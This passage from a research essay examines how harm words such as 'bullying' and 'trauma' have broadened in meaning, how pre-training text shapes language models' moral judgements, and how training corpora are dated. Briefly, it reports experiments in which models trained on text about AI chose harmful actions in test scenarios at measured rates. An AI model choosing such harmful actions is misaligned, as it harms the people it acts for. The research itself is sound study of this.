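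Pisl and colleagues looked at the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023. Severity rose for "depression", while "anxiety" and "trauma" showed no significant trend. The rise for "depression" was no longer significant once they controlled for how closely each passage resembled writing about mental health. Most of the rise seems to come from a change of subject, as the newspaper wrote relatively more about mental health and less about, say, economic depressions.

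They also compared their results with those of an earlier study by Baes, Haslam and Vylomova of a broad collection of American English. In that study, the words addiction, grief, stress and worry moved into milder contexts, while anger and distress did not.

| Word | Psychology abstracts | General American text | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | Milder | Not covered by these studies | No significant trend |
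| Anxiety | More severe | More severe | No significant trend |
| Depression | More severe | More severe | More severe |
| Grief | Not covered by these studies | Milder | No significant trend |
| Stress | Not covered by these studies | Milder | Not covered by these studies |
| Worry | Not covered by these studies | Milder | More severe |

The frequency of "worry" rose in one collection and fell in another, though both should reflect the same culture. Pisl and colleagues conclude that differences between corpora may be larger than the trends researchers are trying to detect. The form of a word also matters, since the newspaper showed a significant trend for "worry" but not for "worried".

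As a group, names of specific mental disorders appeared in less severe contexts over time, but none of the 19 names common enough to analyse separately did. Pisl and colleagues suggest that milder disorders may have joined the group, or that newspapers may have begun to write more about the milder ones.

*Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) covers a longer period, comparing word meanings in the 1910s and the 2000s. It found comparatively large negative shifts for abuse, addiction, harassment and trauma, but not for prejudice. About three-quarters of all the words in the study became more negative, so a negative shift alone does not distinguish harm words from others. Their more negative associations are also hard to reconcile with the idea that these words have simply been diluted.

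### Growing moral concern

In *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023) examined whom writers associate with concern. They chose 84 words for people, animals and parts of nature, 14 in each of six groups: family, allies and associates, marginalised people, outsiders and opponents, animals, and the environment. For every decade from the 1830s to the 1990s, they used word vectors that Hamilton and colleagues had trained on Google Books to measure how much closer each word was to terms such as "care", "compassion" and "sympathy" than to terms such as "apathy" and "neglect".

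The association with concern grew over time, with a standardised slope of 0.12. It grew more for marginalised people than for family and allies, and by the end of the period marginalised people scored about as high as allies. The general increase remained when the researchers left out marginalised people, and when they controlled for how often each word appeared and how positively writers used it. A smaller set of words showed a similar trend in fiction and in a corpus with balanced genres.

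Leach and colleagues describe the trends as generally quite modest, and differences between groups were usually larger than the change over time. Some words on their list are also ambiguous, such as "concerned" and "concerning". The phrase "a law concerning paupers" brings "pauper" closer to the concern words without expressing any sympathy. The researchers repeated the analysis with a different list of care words and got a similar result, so this ambiguity is less likely to explain the whole trend.

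Leach and colleagues found no significant sign that the increase had sped up or slowed down, whereas the use of harm words began rising sharply around 1980. A model trained on recent books could therefore take in at least two changes, a slow one in who receives concern and a faster one in how often writers mention harm.

### Proposed causes

*A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* lists three proposed causes of concept creep: people have become more sensitive to harm, harm has become rarer, and some people widen the concepts on purpose.

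The growth of harm words in books fits the first explanation but supports it only weakly, because the frequency of harm language is part of what it is meant to explain. Differences between individuals provide somewhat more independent evidence. Vylomova and Haslam cite research in which people with broader harm concepts tended to be more empathetic and more politically liberal, and to tie their morality more closely to harm and care. But differences between people at one time do not show that a whole society has changed.

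The second explanation has experimental support. In 2018 David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues published experiments on what they called prevalence-induced concept change. They showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When the experimenters made blue dots rarer, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces looked threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. Similarly, if serious violence becomes rare, people may start to count shoving as violence. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that people underestimate social progress because their definition of hardship expands as hardship declines.

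The experiments show that a concept can widen unintentionally, and that this needs no special sensitivity to harm, since it also happens with colours. They fit only part of the historical record. Scarcity should lead people to accept milder cases along a familiar scale (vertical creep), but the text studies give mixed evidence for that. Scarcity doesn't obviously explain horizontal creep, such as the extension of "bullying" to online abuse, which had not previously existed. Experimental sessions are also much shorter than the decades over which words change meaning.

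The third explanation involves people who deliberately extend a term of condemnation to new targets. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "opprobrium entrepreneurs" for them. Mental health awareness campaigns may have a similar effect without condemning anyone. Pisl and colleagues point out that these campaigns may stress how serious a condition is so that people seek help, and may also encourage more people to see their own difficulties in clinical terms. This would widen a word's meaning and make its context more severe at the same time, much as happened to "anxiety" and "depression".

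Frequent use may help widen a word's meaning. Baes and colleagues found that the use of "trauma" in milder contexts might be linked to its growing frequency. Xiao and colleagues describe research that attributes the word's broadening partly to its rising use. In Vylomova and Haslam's data, however, "trauma" had the steepest rise in use in psychology but broadened only slightly.

These causes could all operate together, and the corpus studies were not designed to test them against one another. The cause may not matter during a language model's training, since the model learns from the resulting text whatever produced it. It would matter for forecasting, because a change that depends on campaigns could reverse when the campaigns end, while one that depends on the harm becoming rarer should continue as long as the harm keeps declining.

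### Broad concepts on the left and the right

Haslam's six concepts all concern suffering or mistreatment, which are especially important in liberal morality. If researchers study only such words, concept creep will look like a left-wing tendency. In *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?*, Harper, Purser and Baguley therefore added three topics that matter more to conservatives: sexual deviance, terrorism and personal responsibility. They asked 592 people in Britain in 2017 and 621 in the United States in 2021 to rate, from 0 to 100, how well various examples fitted each concept.

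Liberals and conservatives generally had broader concepts for their own side's topics. In the American sample, liberals gave examples of homophobia a median rating of 74 as prejudice, while conservatives gave them 32. For forms of protest as terrorism, the medians were 30 for liberals and 61 for conservatives. There were exceptions. People with stronger liberal convictions tended to have a broader concept of first-hand trauma, but narrower concepts of indirect trauma and of common bad experiences such as dropping a phone.

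Harper and colleagues acknowledge that the survey can't show that any concept had widened, because it measured the breadth of people's concepts at only one time. The political differences were larger in the American sample, but the two surveys differed in date as well as country. The book data offer a hint that vocabulary associated with conservative concerns has also grown. Wheeler and colleagues found a steep rise from the mid-1960s in words for threats to the group, including "enemy" and stems for "immigrant" and "terrorist". This rise in frequency doesn't show whether the meaning of "terrorism" widened.

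If these differences carry over into writing, a collection could acquire a broader concept of prejudice simply because liberal authors supplied more of it.

### The gap in evidence about the web

Developers train language models mostly on text from the open web, which none of these studies measured directly. They used books, newspapers, psychology abstracts and curated American English. Vylomova and Haslam, like Xiao and colleagues, used a corpus that included blogs, the part of it most like the web, but both teams left the blogs out because they had no dates.

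It is hard to predict web usage from edited text. Forum users may adopt a new sense of "trauma" faster than newspaper editors, or they may keep using the word as loosely as they always have. Xiao and colleagues warn that even their general corpus came from an unrepresentative group of authors and journalists, so it couldn't show how ordinary people think about anxiety. Forums and comment sections include many more kinds of writers, but they also over-represent people who post often.

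Of these collections, only the *New York Times* articles extend past 2019, and they come from a single newspaper. Most web pages date from after the 1990s, and the largest measured changes in meaning had already happened by then. If usage on the web followed the same course as in psychology abstracts, web pages would contain mostly the later meanings, with little earlier text for comparison. Testing this would require a large sample of web pages with reliable dates.

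## How can training on text turn word use into moral judgement?

During pre-training, an algorithm adjusts a model to predict each next token in documents, without anyone telling the model what "bullying" means or whether office pranks are wrong. Researchers have good evidence that this training builds moral distinctions into a model and that adding certain text can change the model's choices. The evidence that broadening a moral word's meaning has the same effect is indirect.

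### The training loss

For a document of N tokens, the quantity that training reduces is the average next-token loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token t | all tokens before t)

The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gave to the token the writer chose. A probability close to 1 adds almost nothing to the loss, and one close to 0 adds a lot. After each batch of text, the algorithm changes the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss.

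Writers continue similar passages in different ways, so the loss never reaches zero. Suppose the training text contains many scenes like Arlene's, and the writers call 70% of them "bullying" and 30% "teasing". A model that gives "bullying" a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on that word. At 0.9 the average loss is 0.76, because the loss is high on the 30% of scenes called "teasing". The average is lowest, at 0.61, when the probability is 0.7. Training therefore moves the model's probability towards the rate at which writers use the word. If they had called only 20% of such scenes "bullying", training would move the probability towards 0.2.

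Training text rarely contains the exact same scene twice. But a model uses the same parameters for every prediction, so adjusting them on one passage also changes its predictions for similar passages. A model trained on many passages where "bullying" follows repeated jokes and a request to stop will give the word a higher probability in a new scene with those features. It can therefore apply the word to acts that no writer in the corpus labelled.

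### From the label to the verdict

Writers who use the word usually go on to say something about the act. After "this is bullying" may come "and the company has to stop it", and training fits those tokens as well. For a given scene, the chance that a continuation condemns the pranks has two parts:

P(condemn) = P(label) × P(condemn | label) + P(no label) × P(condemn | no label)

The invented figures below show what can happen when a word widens.

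| Invented data | Uses the label | Condemns after the label | Condemns without it | Condemns overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older usage | 20% | 90% | 30% | 42% |
| Wider usage, same force | 70% | 90% | 30% | 72% |
| Wider usage, weaker force | 70% | 50% | 30% | 44% |

The model's verdict becomes much harsher if the word keeps its force when writers extend it to milder acts, but hardly changes if the word loses force as it spreads. The studies of severity in the previous section gave mixed results on which happened. The overall rate would stay at 42% if only people who already condemned such pranks adopted the label.

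The formula describes a model that may write the label before its verdict. When a user asks whether the pranks should stop and the label never appears, the effect depends on what the model computes from the scene. The effect will be strongest if scenes like Arlene's now produce the same internal patterns as clear cases of bullying.

### Moral distinctions inside base models

Researchers often look for such patterns with a linear probe. Each layer of a model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a probe is a simple classifier that tries to distinguish two kinds of sentence using those numbers. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) applied probes to 37 versions of a small base model, OLMo-2 1B, saved during the first 36,000 steps of training. Some sentence pairs differed in one loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted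 the woman". By step 1,000, the probes told these apart 76% of the time. Other pairs depended on context, as when someone lies to her parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" her younger brother. Average accuracy on these pairs did not pass 70% until about step 5,000.

The order partly reflects how easy each set is, since a classifier that only counts words also does better on the loaded words. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained probes on three types of context-dependent sentence and tested them on a fourth type that shared almost none of the contrasting words. The probes were right 85% of the time on the finished model, compared with 60% for word counting. This ability emerged between steps 2,000 and 9,000, when the model had processed less than 1% of its total training text. So a base model seems to learn loaded words almost immediately, and soon afterwards to learn how context changes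 the morality of an act.

A successful probe can still be misleading. In an exploratory study of a larger model, Maruyama and Pace found that a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. The probe performed much worse when they rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined internal features in 14 models that appeared to mark moral content. The features responded largely to the cue word in the prompt. Replacing "morally" with "ethically" reduced their response to about four-fifths of its original level, and replacing it with "logically" reduced it to about a third. In both studies, an apparent moral judgement may be a response to vocabulary.

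Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, went further by changing the internal patterns and observing the answers. They studied seven base models and the seven assistants built from them, using moral foundations theory, which divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they computed a direction, the average difference between the model's internal numbers for about 200 short scenarios and for contrasting ones. They checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

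In all 35 combinations of base model and moral foundation, moral content was linearly separable from a baseline of social conventions. The distance between the two groups ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 times the spread within the groups, so some separations were slight. Authority was the most distinct foundation and loyalty the least. These models had received no assistant training, so the distinctions must come from pre-training.

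Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, changed the distinctions differently in each model family. The distinction for care grew by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and that for sanctity grew by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five distinctions shrank, by between 0.09 and 0.34. The largest Llama model changed little.

Yu and colleagues then added each direction to the model's internal numbers while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 cases, its score for the corresponding moral foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount they added. The directions can therefore affect stated judgements, which a probe alone can't show. But all 14 models were trained on recent text, so comparing them doesn't show whether older or newer usage would have produced different directions.

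A change in the vocabulary of harm might also affect judgements outside harm. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the directions for six moral foundations in a base model were distinct but shared a component. Their average cosine was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral contrasts such as tense and topic. The shared component may still reflect emotional charge rather than morality, because the study did not test a set of emotional but non-moral contrasts. Only one of the six non-moral contrasts, sentiment, concerned emotion.

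### Mention and endorsement

A writer can use a moral word to condemn an act, or mention it without condemning anything. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) distinguishes using words from referring to or quoting them. "Her colleagues are bullying her" uses the word, while "The policy defines 'bullying' on page three" mentions it. A writer can also use the word to dispute a charge, as in "the tribunal found that this was not bullying". The training loss on the word itself is calculated the same way in all three cases, and a word count also counts them equally.

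The words around a moral term differ depending on whether the writer approves of how it is used, and a model learns to predict those words too. If a newspaper prints a thousand columns complaining that people now call every disappointment a trauma, a model trained on them will give a higher probability to "trauma" in such columns and to mockery after it. More frequent use of a word leads the model to endorse that use only if most of the new text is approving, or if the model fails to distinguish approving contexts from critical ones. Hate speech filters do sometimes fail in this way, mistaking a reply that quotes an abusive post for abuse, but that is a classification error and doesn't show how training on quotations affects a model's values.

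Text can mention harmful actions without endorsing them, as in Tice and colleagues' experiment with stories about AI. Many of their stories of good behaviour describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it. The model trained on the stories chose harmful actions far less often, even though the stories mention many such actions.

Repeating a moral statement may also teach a model less than expected. Reblitz-Richardson further trained an early version of OLMo-2 1B on half a million tokens of simple sentences such as "Stealing is wrong". The model learned to predict the sentences very well, but probes separated moral from neutral sentences no better than after training on text by Charles Darwin. Adding random noise to the model's internal numbers also destroyed the distinction somewhat more easily. The model seems to have memorised a sentence pattern. The experiment was brief,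 used a small model, and did not test how the model judges acts, only how well probes could tell moral sentences from neutral ones.

### What frequency can change

Even when a word's frequency doesn't change a model's verdicts, it probably changes which considerations the model mentions unprompted. Suppose 5% of older passages about workplace jokes mention the victim's mental health, compared with 25% of recent ones. If base models match their training text, one trained on the older passages will mention mental health in about 5 of every 100 continuations, and one trained on the recent passages in about 25. Both might reach the same conclusion about the jokes, but their users would come away with different reasons and perhaps a different idea of what is at stake.

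*Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (2024) tried to connect word counts with such habits. It examined the moral values that models cite when they argue about sexist comments, and found that some models used "care" excessively. The researchers counted moral terms in the two public datasets used to fine-tune a model called Zephyr, found that "care" and "caring" were the most frequent, and offered this as the explanation. The count is at best suggestive, because one of the models that overused the word was Falcon, a different model, and "care" is also an ordinary word in sentences that have nothing to do with morality.

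Frequency can also affect whether a model learns an association in a general form. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. The more often the two terms of a fact occurred together in the training text, the more likely the model was to encode the relation as a simple linear pattern. The study didn't test moral words, but if moral associations behave the same way, a model would encode the link between "bullying" and "workplace" more firmly once many writers had made it.

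### A base model as a mixture of periods

A typical corpus contains text from many years, and its writers disagree partly because they wrote at different times. The answer of a base model to a yes-or-no question can be treated as an average over those periods:

P(yes | prompt) = Σ over periods of P(period | prompt) × P(yes | period)

A model's answer to a yes-or-no moral question depends on how much weight the wording of the prompt gives to each period of the training text, and on how often the answer in text from that period is yes. For example, in an invented corpus with an older and a recent period, the question might be whether Arlene's colleagues are bullying her. The answer is yes 20% of the time in the older text and 70% of the time in the recent text.

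| Prompt | Weight of older text | Weight of recent text | Calculation | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 | 55% |
| Modern-sounding | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 | 65% |
| Old-fashioned | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 | 30% |

With neutral wording, the weights are each period's share of the corpus. Other wording shifts them toward the period where it is more common, and the shift is larger when the difference is larger. To move the weights to 0.1 and 0.9, a phrase, perhaps "human resources", has to be about four times as likely in recent text as in older text. The old-fashioned prompt would need wording about nine times as likely in older text as in recent text.

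Small differences in probability can become large differences in output when the software always returns the most probable answer. The neutral prompt, with a 55% probability of "yes", would then produce "yes" every time, while the old-fashioned one, with a 30% probability of "yes", would produce "no" every time.

The same arithmetic can illustrate inherited normative drift. If a later corpus contained only 10% older text and nothing else changed, the neutral prompt would give 65%, the modern-sounding one 69% and the old-fashioned one 45%. The answers would still depend on the wording, but they would all have moved in the same direction. A vintage model is the extreme case, in which older text has a weight of 1 whatever the prompt.

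This account is an inference from the training objective, and it simplifies in two ways. It assumes that wording affects the answer only by indicating a period, but an old-fashioned phrase may also indicate that the writer is a clergyman or a novelist. It also assumes that the model keeps the periods apart, but a real model may blend them or fail to detect the clues to a text's date.

Some research suggests that models infer a whole outlook from small clues. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned models on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The models then expressed matching views on distant topics. Fine-tuning on answers about music, such as a preference for country music, had a similar effect. The parallel with period wording in a prompt is loose because fine-tuning, unlike a prompt, changes a model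 permanently. If it holds, mentioning an "AI assistant" in a prompt should make the model favour recent usage, because hardly any older text contains the phrase.

### Experiments that change the training text

*Alignment Pretraining* remains the best causal evidence that a small share of pre-training text can change a model's dispositions. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, and synthetic stories making up roughly 1% of that text were enough to change how often the models chose harmful actions. Removing most existing text about AI lowered the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 31%, and from 40% to 22% on questions for which the researchers had written no stories. Evidently, the natural discussion of AI on the web had already been shaping the models' choices. Synthetic text also had a larger effect on the base model when it came at the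 very end of training, even though there was only about a tenth as much of it.

The experiment varied stories about AI rather than moral words, so it supports the proposed mechanism only by analogy. The stories also matched the test unusually well, because they showed how AI systems acted and the test was about what an AI assistant would do. In contrast, the texts in which the meaning of "bullying" gradually widened are about people, and their writers often disagree. Tice and colleagues were able to do only one training run for each condition, which makes the small rise after stories of badly behaved AI less certain than the large fall after stories of well-behaved AI.

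Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, came closer to testing a moral association. They further trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents that linked attention to animal welfare with efficiency, innovation and other good results. The documents repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" and "sentient beings" but contained no instructions to care about animals. On 26 questions about animal welfare, graded by another language model, the model trained on these documents scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers.

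That comparison favours the documents, which supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. In a fairer comparison, the model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7%, against 44.8% for one trained on documents about urban density produced in the same way. The animal documents also made the model's answers more compassionate towards humans, though they never mentioned humans. Repeated association, without any moral command, therefore seems able to shift a model's judgements beyond the cases in the text. But some of the documents claimed that AI systems naturally develop empathy, so the model may partly have learned how an AI is supposed to behave. One criterion in the test was whether a reply raised large-scale harm to animals unprompted. The document-trained model did slightly worse on this than the one trained on answers, so unprompted mentions don't explain its higher overall score.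 After 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction tuning, the two models scored almost the same.

Further training can also largely stop a model from acting on principles it learned from documents, even though it still endorses them in conversation. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading voyages. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the pursuit of profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the decisions with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13%, but the model endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before.

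For two of the charter's rules, Baines and colleagues also replaced documents that showed decisions with documents that only described the rule. The model then applied those rules less often. By analogy, accounts of companies disciplining people like Arlene's colleagues might change how a model handles her complaint more than articles that only broaden the definition of bullying. A model trained mostly on such articles might call the pranks bullying when asked but still file her complaint as a minor dispute.

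## Which period does a training corpus speak for?

A base model's answer to a moral question depends partly on how much of its training text comes from each period. Developers rarely publish those shares. They usually state only a cutoff date and say that the training text contains nothing later. *Re-Search* (2026) lists stated cutoffs of August 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and July 2025 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A corpus with a 2025 cutoff can hold text from 2024, 2005 and 1890 in any proportion, so the date doesn't show whether the model learned "bullying" mainly from recent writers or from older ones.

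Even the bound can be unreliable. DeepSeek dates some of the data behind its V4-Flash model to about May 2025, while an audit of the model's behaviour estimated July 2025.

### Three dates for one page

Suppose a retired teacher writes a web page in 2004 about playground fights in 1975, and a crawler, a program that downloads web pages, saves a copy with a 2024 timestamp. The writing date matters most for moral vocabulary, because the teacher will probably use "bullying" as people did in 2004. A model may therefore learn about the 1970s largely from people who describe them in later words.

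Many training collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls, and often the crawl date is the only date available. *DHPLT* (2026), a set of diachronic corpora in many languages, relies on crawl dates because there are too many pages to date by hand. Its creators point out that a crawl can contain pages written before its date but none written after. A new sense of "trauma" in a 2012 crawl must therefore have been in use by 2012, while one in a 2024 crawl could be almost any age.

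Some pages include a publication date, but this can be wrong too. In *ReGKG-2025* (2026), a reconstruction of a news database, 2.9% of records had an archive copy older than the article's supposed publication date. Books can also be misdated. To collect Chinese books composed before 1840 for *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) initially dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century.

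### Old pages in new crawls

A crawler that visits the teacher's page every year makes a new copy each time. Other websites may also copy the page and never update their copies. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found that a 2023 snapshot of Common Crawl contains many versions of Wikipedia articles dating back to 2016. Falcon-RW's developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site from the training data, but the model still learned from Wikipedia text that appeared elsewhere.

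The effect of removing duplicates depends on whether developers look for them within each crawl or across all crawls. If the 2004 page appears in ten crawls and a page from last year in only one, removing duplicates within each crawl leaves the old page counting ten times as much as the new one. *SciTBERT* (2026) notes that FineWeb, a widely used web collection, is deduplicated this way, so the same document may recur across crawls. If developers remove duplicates across all crawls, each page counts once and recent writing gains weight.

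The order in which developers remove duplicates affects how the remaining text is dated. *RedPajama* (2024) removed duplicates from its second web collection by working from the newest crawl back to the oldest, which left fewer unique documents in the older crawls. The teacher's page would survive only as its 2024 copy, and anyone who sorted the collection by crawl year would count 2004 usage as 2024 usage. Working from the oldest crawl forward would keep the copy closest to the writing date.

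Many duplicates also escape removal. In C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, Cheng and colleagues found two copies of a document that differed only in spacing, and others that differed only in citation numbers. Old text that many sites have copied can therefore keep extra weight even after cleaning.

### The effective cutoff

Cheng and colleagues devised a way to estimate which period's text a model fits best, without access to its training data. They call this date the effective cutoff, and it can differ between sources within the same model. The method uses perplexity, which is e raised to the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

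They took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and collected a monthly version of each from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version and averaged the results by month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Because every month covers the same articles, a difference between months can't come from one month having easier topics.

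For models trained on the Pile, a public collection from 2020, perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia versions from March 2020. The collection's Wikipedia copy dates from the same month, and its developers had included it three times. The RedPajama model was trained on data that included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. When Cheng and colleagues searched the training data, they found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, most of them from web crawls.

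Removing duplicates can also make a corpus older in effect. The Pythia suite includes one set of models trained on the full Pile and another trained on a deduplicated version. Without the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, older versions from the web crawls counted for more, and the effective cutoff became earlier.

A later study, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), compared this method with one based on grammar. The study gave base models phrases such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2040 there". A model normally continues the first with "was" and the second with "will". The estimate of the current year is the first year for which present and future verbs are more likely than past ones.

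| Model | End of training data | Best-fitting Wikipedia version | Year from verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | Early 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |

Across 13 models, the verb estimate missed the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average and the Wikipedia estimate by 2.71 years, so the verb test is clearly better for finding where the data ends. But the two methods probably measure different things. The tense of a verb after a recent year depends heavily on the newest text, while the best-fitting Wikipedia version depends on which copies are most numerous. A word's usual sense should depend more on the bulk of the text than on its newest part, so the older Wikipedia date may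 be more informative about moral vocabulary. That date still applies only to Wikipedia articles, which other sites copy unusually often.

### How old the documents are

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated when the documents in C4 were written. They sampled a million web addresses and looked up when the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, had first recorded each one. They estimate that 92% of the documents were written between 2011 and 2019. A smaller but appreciable share was 10 to 20 years old when the crawler collected it.

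*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) applied a similar method to samples of 10,000 documents from several collections. Documents from the five years before September 2023 dominated RedPajama and OSCAR, another web collection. Others, including C4, had a larger share from the early 2010s or earlier. Two collections of academic papers also contained some text from before the internet.

These estimates can be too early or too late. The Internet Archive may first record a page months after its creation, and the page's owner may have rewritten the text since then. The method also dates old text by when it was posted, so a Victorian novel put online in 2015 is dated to 2015. The Archive had records for only about 65% of the addresses in C4.

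For newer collections, the published figures are mostly crawl dates. *Dolma* (2024) draws on crawls from January 2020 to early 2023, along with C4. The collection behind *DHPLT* has relatively few documents from crawls before 2017, with peaks in 2020 and 2024. Because old pages recur in later crawls, these dates make the text look newer than it is.

News archives have more reliable dates and also lean towards recent years. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues compiled English news from 1969 to 2019 for a 2021 paper that shares the title *Mind the Gap* with the 2026 study of values. In one of their training sets, 34.8% of the documents came from 2018 and 2019. This share was somewhat higher because they filled the set starting with the newest articles, but they also report that the number of new documents had been growing exponentially.

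Library books, by contrast, skew toward older text. In *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a collection from Harvard's library, about 44% of the volumes date from the nineteenth century and 0.1% from the twenty-first. The collection contains 242 billion tokens, which would make up about 4% of a corpus of 6 trillion, so a developer could add all of it and still have a mostly recent corpus.

### Data age and performance

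Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested whether the age of pre-training text affects a finished model. They built four versions of C4, with pages crawled no later than 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each. They then fine-tuned the models on five tasks using news, tweets and scientific text, and tested them on examples from different years.

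Performance fell by an average of 0.41 points for each year between the pre-training data and the test, compared with 2.84 points for each year between the fine-tuning data and the test. The pre-training effect persisted even when the researchers fine-tuned a model on the full training set from years that matched the test. Performance fell more steeply when the test was newer than the pre-training data, but the 2022 models also did worse than earlier ones on tests from the Obama years. The researchers found no comparable effect of pre-training age in much smaller models with 20 million parameters.

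These results are about task performance, not values. They make it plausible that a model's moral judgements could also keep a trace of the pre-training period after later training, but nobody asked these models to judge a case like Arlene's. The four corpora also overlapped, because each later version could include older pages, so models trained on text from entirely separate periods might differ more.

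The text itself changed across the four versions, with later ones scoring slightly lower for toxicity (insults, threats and obscenity) and higher for positive sentiment. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found shifts in words, grammar and topics across crawl years in three large collections, including an educational subset of FineWeb. Neither study measured the breadth of harm words, so they show only that a training corpus's language varies with its date.

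### The weight of recent senses

A word that has become more common leans towards recent years even more than the corpus does. Suppose that writers produced 20% of a corpus before 2000 and 80% after it, and that "bullying" occurs 5 times per million words in the older text and 20 times in the newer text. The share of its occurrences that come from the newer text is then:

(0.8 × 20) ÷ (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5) = 16 ÷ 17 ≈ 94%

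Training on this corpus would expose a model to the newer uses 16 times as often as the older ones, even though the word was in use for much longer before 2000 than it has been since. So when a user asks whether Arlene's colleagues are "bullying" her, the word is also a cue that the question is modern.

The figures are invented, and none of the studies above dated the uses of a particular moral word in a training corpus. A researcher could do this by sampling documents that contain "bullying", estimating when people wrote them and sorting the uses by sense. The result would probably differ between words. Several harm words changed most between the 1980s and the 1990s, so their use may hardly differ between a web corpus that ends in 2019 and one that ends in 2025. Words for prejudice surged in the 2010s, so the cutoff date could matter more for them.

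Changes shortly before a cutoff have less influence because a corpus contains little text from those months. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in their scores. Claude Sonnet 4, for which Anthropic stated a cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 out of 2 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Part of the first drop came from more frequent refusals, which post-training may have encouraged. xAI's Grok-4 scored steadily until late 2024.

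Recent years are thinly covered partly because people keep writing about a year long after it has ended. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that in the pre-training data for OLMo 2, which ended in 2023, the year that most often followed the word "In" was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second. When they asked the base models to complete sentences about the latest Olympic host or Nobel laureate, 81% of the answers were real but out of date, and only 4% were current.

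The same thing happened with much older text. Liu tested the pre-1840 model on histories compiled later and divided its uncertainty by that of a modern model. The ratio was 0.88 for events of the 1770s, 1.04 for the 1820s and 1.20 for the 1840s. It rose gradually, starting well before 1840, because the court chronicles that dominate the later part of the corpus end in 1820. Officials did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856.

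Writers can use a new sense of a word in any text, so it can enter a corpus before historians write about the period. But it has to appear often enough to affect how a model uses the word, because the corpus also contains the older senses. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2022 would have been trained on some articles from the fall in prejudice terms that Rozado reported for American news, but on many more from the rise before it. It would probably use the terms more like a writer of 2019 than one of late 2022.

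Telling the model today's date may not correct this. When van Adrichem and colleagues named a year in a small OLMo 2 model's instructions, the model gave that year as the current one 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses shifted to match the year in only 1.7% of cases. If moral usage is as deeply learned as tense, which nobody has tested, a model could correctly give the year as 2026 and still use "trauma" in the sense most common in its corpus.

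### Text written by machines

Machine-written text weakens the link between a page's date and the usage in it, and this problem is older than chatbots. Dodge and colleagues found that Google's patent site supplied more of C4's text than any other website, and that about a tenth or more of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English. Google translates such patents by machine, so the English wording of an old Japanese patent may be newer than the patent itself.
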